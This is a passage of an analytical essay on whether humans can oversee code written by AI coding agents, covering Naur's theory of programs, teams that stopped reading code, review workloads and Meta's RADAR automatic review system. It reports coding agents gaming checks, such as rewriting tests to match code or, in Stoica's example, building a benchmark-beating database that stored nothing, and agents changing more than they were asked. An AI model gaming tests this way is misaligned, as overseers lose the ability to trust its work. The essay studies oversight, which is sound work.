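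The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle: someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things:

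- say which aspect of the world each part of the program corresponds to
- justify why each part is the way it is
- see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and change it accordingly.

Naur's main evidence is the story of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer, and received the annotated code, extensive written discussions of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The structure already provided for what they needed, and the documentation discussed this at length. Group A spotted the mistakes at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About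 ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

His second case is a system for monitoring factories, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years and relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code. They couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had the producer's documentation and guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

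Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes clear only when someone needs to change it. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone.

The two cases don't establish anything that strong. They come from Naur's own experience or from people who were involved, and they show that particular readers failed with particular documents. Group B also eventually got a working compiler. The readers didn't learn from the documents how to change the program without spoiling it, which matters a great deal to a maintainer but less to an overseer who must decide whether this version is safe to use.

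### When the author's session has ended

Much of a coding agent's information about a particular job is in its context, the text the model is working from, which includes its instructions, the files it has opened, its test results and its own reasoning. When the session ends, that information is lost unless something has saved it. A new session may use the same model, with the same general skill, but its information about the program has to come from whatever text remains, so by Naur's definition the program can die the day it is written.

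Saving the agent's plans and notes could be a good remedy for the kind of gap that Clancey found. An agent can record far more than a human programmer would have patience for, including every alternative it rejected and every test that failed. A single line would have filled Clancey's gap: "prevents permanent staining of the teeth; may be overridden if the infection threatens life". A doctor could check that line against ordinary medical knowledge without talking to its author.

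Naur's compiler is a harder case, because group B had notes of this kind. They struggled to recognise which parts of the existing design were relevant to a new demand. A new AI session has some advantages over group B, since it can read all the documentation before every change and doesn't get bored. Naur's story suggests a way to test whether that is enough. Someone could give one the code and the notes, ask for an extension, and have people who know the design judge whether the agent used the existing structure or worked around it.

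Even if the new session passed, the theory would only have moved from one agent to another, and the overseer would still lack it. The overseer has to rely on the notes or the agent's answers, and either may be a plausible story made up afterwards. By 1993 Clancey had come to see the reasons for a rule as a record of what was wrong with the previous version, useful to whoever had to improve the next one, rather than as objective proof that the rule was correct. Notes written in that spirit are easier to check. Anyone can rerun the tests to check a note that a threshold of 60 caused eleven tests to fail and 40 caused none, but the overseer learns very little from a note that the chosen design was cleaner.

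Naur's remedy was for newcomers to work closely with people who already had the theory. An overseer could do something similar by discussing the plan before the agent writes the code and asking about alternatives while it works. This is probably better than reading notes afterwards, but it takes human time that coding agents are supposed to save.

### Tasks that may have no short description

Some jobs may be so complicated that any program for them would be illegible. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued this in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a reply to people who blame the difficulty of understanding language models on their enormous matrices of numbers. 1a3orn attributes most of the difficulty to what the model has to represent. A network trained on images develops detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. People write about nearly everything, real and imagined, so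 a model that predicts their writing needs a correspondingly complicated representation of the world. 1a3orn predicts that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be just as hard to interpret at first.

The idea is older than language models. Weizenbaum's 1972 article quotes Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, as expecting that much of the apparent complexity of programs would turn out to be the complexity of their environment. Weizenbaum found this obvious ("To what else could it possibly be due?"), though he disagreed with Simon about nearly everything else.

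The way a program came about may also make it hard to understand. Weizenbaum's patchworks were complicated partly because of their history. Neural networks add further difficulties. 1a3orn is right that researchers have worked out how some small networks function, but Hilton's 432-weight network is still far harder to understand than the one line of code that does the same job.

A counting argument proves that most conceivable tasks have no short program. Take a task with 20 yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of inputs, so a complete table of answers takes up 1,048,576 bits. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 such tables, one for each possible task, but fewer than 2 to the power of 1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits. The shortest program for all but a tiny fraction of these tasks is therefore at least a million bits long, which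 is nearly as long as the table.

This doesn't settle the question for the tasks people care about, which are not a random selection. A neural network can learn a task from examples only if the answers follow some pattern. But that pattern might involve millions of details, and nobody knows how many of them a legible program could leave out.

A former robotics developer argued in an online debate that even a vast workforce of AI programmers could not build intelligent systems out of explicit rules, a task at which human teams had failed for lack of labour. The developer challenged readers to write a function that counts the palm trees in a photograph, given as a grid of coloured dots. A 4K image consists of about 25 million numbers, and no single number represents a leaf. The developer expected any working function to be another huge block of numbers with added complications, because even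 the simplest methods that had worked in robotics soon became a mass of linear algebra and calculus.

The developer conceded that such a workforce might, at enormous cost, write out a chatbot's knowledge of the world in a form that another superintelligence could understand. That system would be explicit but not legible to a human overseer. The developer also expected it to fail when someone deliberately confronted it with situations its authors hadn't foreseen.

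One reply was that many useful tasks are not like counting palm trees. Someone could train a network on 10,000 examples to predict the positions of the planets, but would do much better to write down Newton's laws. Explicit rules may be especially valuable where examples are scarce, as they often are for robots or anyone learning a new job. Another reply was that fuzzy categories may not be the obstacle. Classical logic can't handle them, but some other mathematical notation might, while still letting people reason about what the system does.

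In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a researcher who works on explicit probabilistic models gave three examples of large systems that people wrote and can use and modify: the Unity game engine, Pixar's program for turning scenes into images, and an epidemic simulator. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand completely, but the researcher considered them far more interpretable than learned models. They resemble Mathlab more than the military patchworks, because each is based on theory, such as optics or the spread of disease, that a reader can learn from a textbook. The person replying did not dispute the examples, but thought that any model simple enough to interpret would be too simple for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

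Most systems an overseer has to judge fall between Newton's laws and a model of everything. A program that manages a plantation might use a learned component to count the palm trees and explicit rules to decide how much water to order. The overseer can read the rules and confirm that they never order more than the reservoir holds. But if the learned component mistakes a row of lamp posts for trees, the rules will calculate the wrong amount of water even though their logic is correct.

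## The case that people no longer need to read the code

If nobody fully understood many large programs even when people wrote them, the people who approved those programs must have relied on something besides reading the code. Holders of the third view conclude that reading was always just one way to decide whether to trust code, and that other ways now work better.

Addy Osmani, an engineer who writes about AI-assisted programming, used to advise developers to review every line of generated code. He withdrew that advice in *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026). He still wants some review of every change and a person responsible for the decision to ship it, but that person need not have read every line. He expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust that code. How soon that happens depends on how much it takes to check work that nobody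 has read and to undo the failures that the checks miss. Osmani says he isn't neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code.

Others reach a similar position because they are pessimistic about people. Rašić (2026), in *We're all bad at writing software*, trusts neither language models nor human programmers, and thinks correct and secure software has always come from diligent testing and debugging. Careful reading was also rarer than it may seem in hindsight. Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review!*, recalls that in 1976 Michael Fagan published a rigorous method for inspecting code, with formal roles and checklists, and that hardly anyone used it. Most teams asked a colleague to take a look.

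Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, goes further in *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 2026). He predicts that as models learn to optimise, they will abandon the habits that make human code clear, much as chess programs moved beyond human play once they trained against themselves. Programs would become "algorithmic objects" that people can test from the outside but barely understand, and AI tools would establish whether they are correct and safe. People couldn't read such programs even if they tried, unlike the code Osmani mostly discusses, which they could read but don't. Shavit accepts that today's tools still write tidy programs.

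### Teams that stopped reading

The security company StrongDM set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. Two of the team's rules are that people must not write the code and must not review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

Ordinary tests were too weak for this, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match the code. The team therefore switched to "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. It uses a language model to judge the results and measures "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. It also built working imitations of Slack, Google Docs and other services that its software depends on, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

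Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team. He visited the company in October 2025 and found it notable that the software managed user permissions, since security software was the last thing he expected anyone to build from unreviewed code. He was less keen on the price, as McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month.

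A satisfaction score also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. If 980 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the score is 98% whether the other 20 involve a slow page or a former employee who can still open the company's files. An overseer therefore has to look at the failures too.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment with a looser rule, under which people could review pull requests but didn't have to. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the code for an internal product, about a million lines, in five months. In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that most human review now happened after the code was merged.

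The team relied on agents to review each other's changes, and on automatic checks to protect the design. For example, each part of the product has a fixed series of layers, and a check rejects code that uses another layer in the wrong direction. Enforced boundaries like this limit how many interactions anyone has to consider. When a missing timeout sets off an alert, Lopopolo can have Codex add the timeout and change the written rules to require one on every network call. Later agents then get the rule even if no person remembers it.

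Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, and the team had started with an empty repository. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, points out that most teams aren't building from scratch. Their situation is more like that of self-driving cars, which have to share the road with human drivers.

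Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the team has kept some human review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post that Osmani co-wrote, reports that a classifier rates the risk of each change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need human review. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

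That is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts. A merge is also reverted only when somebody notices a problem.

### Three other grounds for trust

An overseer who hasn't read a component can rely on an independent check of it, on the track record of the system that wrote it, or on the ability to detect and undo failures in use. The teams above combine all three to some extent, but each method can fail in its own way.

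A check is useful only if it doesn't repeat the author's mistake. The computer scientist Murat Demirbas explains in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Metadata, 2026) that verification finds errors because someone writes the specification and the code separately, and the two disagree. If a model derives the code from the specification, any mistake in the specification ends up in both. In *Human PR Review Is Next* (2026), Martin tries to keep the specification and the code separate. His working rule is not to read the code, though he admits this isn't safe. He writes the requirements and does the final user tests himself, and has different models review the code. For a service that reports live football scores, he would compare its scores with the actual game.

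Review is less independent when the same model writes and reviews the code. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) notes that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model found serious bugs in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had passed.

A check can go badly wrong. In a talk that Demirbas summarises in Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica described asking an agent to build the fastest possible key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under each key. One version was six times faster than anything before it, but it stored nothing. The benchmark calculated each value from its key by a fixed formula, so the agent had written a database that recalculated the values on request with the same formula.

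A person reading that code would have seen immediately that the database didn't save anything. A test that stored a random value and read it back would also have caught the trick. But somebody has to think of that test beforehand, whereas a reader can notice a problem nobody anticipated.

Outside testers can supply some of this imagination. *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) reports 96 issues in a database that Jepsen, Kingsbury's testing company, describes as built "for and with AI". The issues included data loss and deleted tables that came back in distorted form. Most appeared with one server, one user program and no equipment failures. The database's developer, Orkes, paid for the tests and had apparently fixed all but ten of the issues by the last version Kingsbury tested. The case for hiring outside testers is strong whether or not anyone at Orkes had read the code.

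People trust an experienced colleague's code because of the colleague's record. Storm and Shamim (2026) report in *Five months treating bugs like patients* that a group of agents at Cockroach Labs handled over a million lines in five months with only seven reverts. This record is some reason to trust the same system with similar work, but it is a weaker guide after the model is updated. Lopopolo's team used several versions of GPT-5 during its project, and one was less likely than its predecessor to wait for slow commands. The engineers had to rework the process that assembles the program so that it finished in under a minute. The change in the model's behavior was harmless, but it shows that a new version can behave differently in the same job.

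Undoing failures works best when they are easy to notice and do little harm. The Claude Code team releases new features to employees first and can switch them off quickly. Lopopolo says that his team puts few obstacles in the way of a merge because corrections are easy and waiting wastes a lot of time. This approach makes sense for a misplaced button. But it can't undo a leak of medical records, and it helps only partly if a program has miscalculated pensions for two years before anyone notices.

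Ward (2026), in *The last reader*, replies that human reading doesn't reliably prevent irreversible harm either. His example is a set of security flaws that sat for more than a decade in the code of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. In 2024 a developer saw signs of one while fixing another bug, but nobody found a concrete way to exploit it, and work on a fix stalled. In 2026 security researchers turned the flaws into working attacks with the help of AI models. Ward is right that reading missed the danger for years, but the developer did notice signs of a flaw, so the case doesn't show that people's attention to the code was worthless. Ward also grants that it doesn't prove agents would have found the flaws without skilled people directing them.

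### The comparison with compilers

Almost nobody reads a compiler's output, and some people think the same will become true of AI-written code. A commenter on Shavit's article, who began writing machine-level code around 1980, sees AI as one more level of abstraction. The instructions people give to an agent would become the new source code, and people would no longer need to read the Python or Rust.

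Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because the source language has a defined meaning, the compiler gives repeatable output, and people have used the language and compiler together for decades.

Unlike a compiler, a coding agent usually has no defined source language. In Python, `a != b` has a definite meaning, so anyone can prove that a compiler has translated it wrongly. A plain-English request for the warning light leaves the tolerance for fractional readings open, so the agent has to pick one, and the user can't show from the request that it picked the wrong one. Stoica calls this a requirement gap, because people always intend more than they put in the prompt. Demirbas calls it an "intent gap" and doesn't expect better models to close it.

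Real programming languages are less precisely defined than the comparison suggests. Mark Seemann, a programmer who blogs at blog.ploeh.dk, observes that the features people find convenient often make a language hard to specify formally. He speculates that models could use a simpler language with a complete mathematical definition. That would remove ambiguity from the code, but someone would still have to check that the code matched what the user meant.

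Agents don't give repeatable output either. A compiler with the same settings normally translates a program the same way each time, so a test of one translation is also evidence about the next. Osmani says nobody can certify an agent the way they certified older code generators, because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. This matters much more if a team throws the code away and keeps only the specification. If the team keeps the code, the stored program doesn't change and earlier tests of it remain valid.

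StrongDM has tried something close to that. According to Willison, it released its coding agent, Attractor, as three documents with no code, for users to give to their own coding agents. Two users will probably get different programs, and a bug that one of them fixes may not exist in the other's. Lars Marowsky-Brée, replying to a post by Jonathan Corbet, accepts that specifications could replace code review, but only once AI translates them reliably, reproducibly and deterministically.

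Coding agents come closest to matching compilers in shared use. A popular compiler has translated so many programs that someone has probably already met any given fault, and one repair helps everyone. Coding agents have many users too, but developers replace the models every few months, and each program an agent writes is new. So an overseer can't conclude that a particular program is sound just because many other users are satisfied with the agent.

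The comparison between coding agents and compilers works best when an agent is doing something close to translation, such as moving a program from one language to another. The old program defines what the new one should do, and a team can run both and compare the results. When an agent builds something from a short request, it makes many decisions that compilers leave to the programmer.

Reading source code has never been a complete safeguard. Thompson (1984) concluded in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that it isn't enough if the tools that process the code are untrusted. An overseer who reads every line of Python still depends on other software to run it as written. Supporters of the third view can fairly point out that everyone already trusts a great deal of unread code, but they still need a reason to trust each new piece.

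### Code quality without human readers

Many rules of good programming exist because human attention is limited, so Seemann wonders whether they will still matter when people no longer read the code. For example, programmers avoid copying the same calculation into twelve places because a person who has to change it may miss one. The copies might be harmless if an agent could reliably find and change them all.

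But agents might find some program structures slower and more expensive to change too, and nobody yet knows which ones. Seemann thinks that models might learn to avoid these problems much faster than people learned to avoid theirs. If the models didn't learn, they could produce a program that they couldn't repair and that was far too complicated for people to troubleshoot.

Ward is more confident. He no longer reads code, and he would have agents enforce the programming standards that make code correct. He would drop the standards that only make it readable for people.

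Many rules do both jobs, however. A misleading variable name can mislead the next agent as well as a person, because both read the same text. Lopopolo's experience also suggests that code quality still affects how well agents work. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, and the engineers were soon spending every Friday cleaning up. They now have agents do this continually. The team stopped trying to make all the code suit human taste, but had to work quite hard to keep it legible to Codex.

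### What else people got from reading

Code review did more than find mistakes. Osmani cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 classified review comments were about defects. The others included suggestions for better approaches, explanations and reminders of the team's norms. Three months before he changed his advice, Osmani noted in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that teams learned how their systems fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes.

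Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, worries that companies will automate the search for bugs and lose the other benefits of code review. Changes handled by Meta's automated review system are reverted about a third as often as other changes, but the system handles only changes of low to medium risk, so the comparison overstates how well it performs. Its developers warn that people may pass on less knowledge as automation expands. A team that stops reading code could discuss design and teach new engineers in other ways, but it would have to set aside time for this. Martin, who has stopped reading code, agrees that these benefits no longer come automatically.

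Review also makes somebody responsible. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that at StrongDM no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the imitation services, although existing law assumes that someone looked at the work. Osmani proposes keeping a named person responsible for the decision to ship. Large companies already separate approval from detailed reading to some degree. At Google, according to its engineering guide on Abseil, one colleague checks that a change is correct, and the owner of that part of the code can approve it without studying every line.

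At Google, though, the owner can rely on a colleague who did study the change. If nobody has studied it, the owner may be blamed for a failure they had no real chance to prevent. Naming an owner is useful only if that person can see the results of the checks, understands what the checks leave out, and has the authority to reject the change.

People's ability to step in is probably the hardest thing to replace. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. That is normal for a large system, but a human team used to have people who each knew a part well. Shavit thinks this knowledge is no longer necessary, because people can always bring back the AI that wrote the code to analyse or change it. That works for most faults, but it helps little when the agent has already failed to repair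 the fault several times, or when the overseer suspects the agent of causing it. A team could test how well its engineers can still step in by planting a fault and asking one of them to find and fix it without the agent.

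## Can people read as much code as machines write?

Some teams stopped reading code because they believed they had something better, but others fell behind. A few companies have published figures showing how quickly this can happen.

### How much code agents write

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Claude Code came out as a research preview, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

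The 80% figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers this a conservative count, because its tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code.

Later reports are consistent with this. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). An Anthropic employee told Willison that Claude Tag, an agent that takes requests in chat channels, merges 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and by November it was reviewing that code too, according to Osmani's *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (2026).

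An overseer's workload depends more on the total number of changes than on Claude's share of them. Wang reports that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes for one minute each would take 500 hours, or a full working day for about 62 people. At ten minutes each, it would take 625 people.

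Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, and Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. But the number of lines is close to the right measure of how much work it takes to read the code, because useless lines take time to read too.

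Meta's figures are lower, but they describe a much larger and older company. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that significant lines per change landed by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that increase to coding agents. If both averages apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines (2.059 × 1.51). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

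Much of the extra code never becomes a new product or version. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that autonomous agents increased commits (saved sets of changes) by 180% but releases by only 30%. An overseer who approves releases would have 1.3 times as many decisions, but each release would contain about 2.2 times as many commits (2.8 / 1.3).

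### How much one person can read

Suppose each Meta developer used to spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code. Reading 3.1 times as many lines at the same speed would take 15.5 hours. With Anthropic's eightfold growth, it would take 40 hours, a full work week.

The gap is wider for one person working with a fast agent. *Coherence at Claude Code speed* (McBee, 2026), a talk at Anthropic's developer conference, describes a founder who produces about 10,000 lines a day with Claude Code. To read that much in eight hours, he would have to read 1,250 lines an hour, or about one line every three seconds without a break.

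Careful reading is slower than that, but the speed varies with the code and the reader, so the table uses three assumed speeds. It also assumes that every line needs reading and that the reader can read for four hours a day, because they also have to direct the agent.

| Assumed speed | Lines read in four hours | Share of 10,000 lines | Readers needed for all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 lines an hour | 600 | 6% | 17 |
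| 300 lines an hour | 1,200 | 12% | 9 |
| 600 lines an hour | 2,400 | 24% | 5 |

The middle speed allows twelve seconds per line, including the time it takes to look up other code that the line uses.

The result depends on whether output includes code that is never committed. Bhati cites a set of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into commits. At that rate, people would need to read only 4,400 of these 10,000 lines. One person could read 27% of those 4,400 lines at the middle speed and a little over half at the fastest.

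A team could read everything, but it would need several readers for each person directing an agent. OpenAI's experiment with Codex produced a million lines of code in five months, or roughly 9,000 per working day for the whole team. At the middle reading speed, about eight people would have had to spend half of every working day reading. A company might pay for that if the software controlled a reactor, but probably not for an internal tool.

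### What happens when reviewers fall behind

Reviewers sometimes approve code that they have no time to read. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati report that AI tools increased the volume of code at Salesforce by about 30%, and pull requests regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer to arrive, but the time people spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati conclude that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with these changes.

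Some very large changes are repetitive and quick to check, so less time per change doesn't prove that people were careless. But Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says many of the company's pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads" after code output per engineer tripled in a year. Before the company introduced AI reviewers, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments. Some of the other 84% presumably needed none, but the figure doesn't show how many.

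For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered a question about line-by-line review, 140 (69%) agreed that it could not keep up with agent-generated code. The researchers recruited participants in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and the paid survey site Prolific, and did not aim for a representative sample. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. Of the participants who gave a country, 64% lived in the United States.

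The survey measures opinions, and developers who feel overwhelmed may have been more willing to take part. In the same survey, 52% of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. At least a fifth must have given both answers. These developers may read everything and have a growing queue, or they may slow the agent to a pace they can follow. Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

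### Choosing what to read

The main reply to these figures is that nobody has to read everything. An overseer who has time to read 12% of the lines can still do the job well if nearly all the dangerous lines are in that 12%. Bhati argues that the amount of review should depend on risk. A high-risk change might need several independent tests, approval by the code's owner and a trial on a small group of users, while a correction to the documentation would need much less review. Skipping a review also saves the author's time. At Google, authors actively work on an average change for about 60 minutes between sending it for review and submitting it.

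The simplest way to choose which changes a person should review is by their location in the code. According to paddo, the code that always needs human review at Anthropic includes billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control automatic tests. Software can apply this rule without analyzing what a change does. However, the rule can miss changes elsewhere that affect billing, such as a change to how a shared function rounds numbers.

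Developers who choose for themselves don't clearly choose by risk. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy people gave their agents in eleven kinds of work, including documentation, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between the kinds of work explained only 2.1%. (Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may reflect sensible choices by individuals.)

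The researchers also asked about seven types of action that agents request permission for, such as running commands or reading sensitive files. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven without close review more often than other developers did. Some of these actions, such as deleting data, may leave no trace in the code, so even a person who read every line could miss them. The researchers didn't ask which code people chose to read, but the answers are a reason to write down rules for review instead of relying on habit.

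### How Meta's RADAR decides

Meta uses a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) on a large scale to decide which code changes can be merged without a person reading them first. The system has separate routes for changes written by people and changes from automated sources.

One of the automated sources is RACER, a coding agent that does well-defined chores such as deleting code that nothing uses. RACER works from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts that each cover one type of change. A change from RACER goes through five steps:

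1. **The runbook's record.** Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, and people must rarely have reverted or rejected its changes. It must also have landed a minimum number of changes. Each runbook has a daily limit, which can be as high as 2,000 changes.
2. **Fixed rules.** RADAR sends the change to a person if it touches open-source code, code that falls under the US financial reporting law known as SOX, or anything else that requires an additional review.
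3. **A risk score.** A machine learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. If the runbook is on a list of those with strong safety records, the change passes if it is among the safest 50%. Otherwise it has to be among the safest 20%.
4. **A reading by a language model.** The model sorts each part of the change into safe types, such as formatting or added tests, and looks for signs of danger, such as logic errors or security holes. The change passes only if every part is safe and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
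5. **A delay.** The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then lands.

If the change fails any of the checks, a person has to review it.

When a person writes the change, the default rule is stricter, and only the safest 5% pass the risk score. The author must also have a suitable role and share responsibility for responding to failures. If the change passes, the author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A second set of checks determines whether RADAR can waive that later review too.

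RADAR accepts a change without using the risk score or the language model if the change was made by a deterministic script that people have already approved. The script makes a fully specified edit throughout the codebase, such as replacing calls to an old function with calls to a new one. This is Skalse's proposal on a small scale, since people check a program once instead of checking each of its outputs. If a language model generates the edits, RADAR has to check each one.

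### RADAR's results

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes, landed 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. The changes it reviewed were reverted less often than others and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

RADAR selects changes that it predicts will be harmless, which could by itself explain why its incident rate is a fiftieth of the rate for other changes. Suppose that, of 10,000 changes, the safer half would cause one incident and the riskier half 50, whoever reviewed them. If RADAR approved exactly the safer half, its incident rate would be a fiftieth of the rate for the rest. The comparison is good evidence that RADAR can find low-risk changes, but much weaker evidence that those changes were as safe as they would have been with human review.

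Meta could test that by having people also review a random sample of the eligible changes and comparing the results. Adams and colleagues do say that experts examined all the incidents, and they seem to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, human review would have added little for these changes.

They also report that RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%, with no observed decline in safety, after Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. However, they don't give the earlier approval rate, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. They also say RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell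 by 35%, which is more believable.

The risk score's errors can be measured. Adams and colleagues say, for example, that flagging 10% of changes can catch 60% of those that cause incidents. If 50 out of 10,000 changes will cause incidents, a team that reads the 1,000 flagged changes will read 30 of the 50, along with 970 harmless ones. The other 20 are among the 9,000 changes that nobody reads.

In this example, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but the score still misses 40% of the dangerous changes. RADAR's thresholds exclude far more than 10% of changes, so the score should miss fewer dangerous ones at those thresholds, but Adams and colleagues don't report how many it misses.

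### Whether anyone can judge risk without reading

Some of RADAR's evidence doesn't require reading the code. Software can establish which files a change touches, where it came from and what happened after similar changes. But Adams and colleagues accept that such checks can't determine what a change does. Replacing `<` with `<=` in a permission check could let the wrong people in, while deleting 3,000 unused lines may have no effect.

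RADAR relies on the language model to read the code and tell such cases apart. It therefore reduces how much code people have to read, largely by having a machine read it instead. That solves the problem of volume, but the overseer now has to trust an AI reviewer. One of Meta's organisations effectively skips the risk score for changes from automated sources and relies on the language model directly.

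This is an odd position for anyone who favours explicit code because people can inspect it. People can still read the code, but two learned components determine which parts they will see. A risk model trained on past incidents may also be slow to recognise new kinds of mistake, such as those a new coding model introduces.

An overseer can check the selection by reading a random sample of the changes that were merged automatically. The sample size needed hardly depends on how much code there is, so this is one of the few forms of human reading that can keep up with agents. If someone reads 300 changes and finds no serious fault, the rate of serious faults is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would give only a 5% chance of drawing 300 clean changes. This assumes that the reader would recognise a serious fault.

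However, a serious-fault rate of 1% may be too high. On a day with 25,000 reviews and an approval rate of about 60%, RADAR would approve about 15,000 changes, and a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 150 serious faults. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, people would have to read about 30,000 changes without finding a fault. People can therefore detect a bad selection system by sampling, but showing that one is good enough for critical software would take an enormous amount of reading. For the same reason, people can infer only so much from a runbook's clean record over 60 days.

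### Small modules with fixed interfaces

The second reply is that people don't need to read most of the code in a well-organised program. If the program consists of small modules, each with a fixed interface, people can concentrate on the interfaces, which define what other modules can call and what those calls return.

Suppose an agent writes McBee's 10,000 lines as 20 modules of 500 lines, each with a 30-line interface. The interfaces add up to 600 lines, which an overseer can read in two hours at 300 lines an hour. If the agent rewrites the inside of a module the next day without changing its interface, the overseer has no new interface to read.

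McBee says good boundaries let him rewrite his product's entire backend, the part users don't see, in one evening. He puts instructions for the agent in every directory and keeps a table of which documentation is out of date. His experience suggests that one person can keep a program coherent at this speed, but he is judging his own project, and coherent code can still contain faults.

This approach requires somebody to draw sensible boundaries between modules and the agent to keep each change within one module where possible. Agents often don't do this. Appajodu and Boyapati found that AI-generated pull requests often combined server code, configuration, tests and parts of the user interface. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they intervened because an agent had changed more than they asked for, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain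 over time.

Someone who reads only the interfaces between modules can miss a serious fault if an interface is incomplete. Suppose an interface specifies that a module returns an item's price in euros, but not what it returns when the exchange rate is unavailable. If the module returns zero in that case and another module treats zero as a real price, the shop will give its goods away.

Even a complete interface doesn't limit what a module does besides answering requests. A module whose interface only offers date formatting could also copy customer records to an outside server. An overseer can rule that out without reading the module only if the system that runs it blocks its access to the records and the network. The overseer then has to read the list of permissions as well as the interface, and have some evidence, such as tests, that the code does what the interface specifies.

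Fixed interfaces also make it easier to choose what to read. Software can flag every change to an interface or permission list for human review without predicting how risky the change is. But if agents revise the interfaces as freely as the code behind them, people will have to reread every module that uses an interface each time that interface changes.

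## Do people understand the machine-written code they read?

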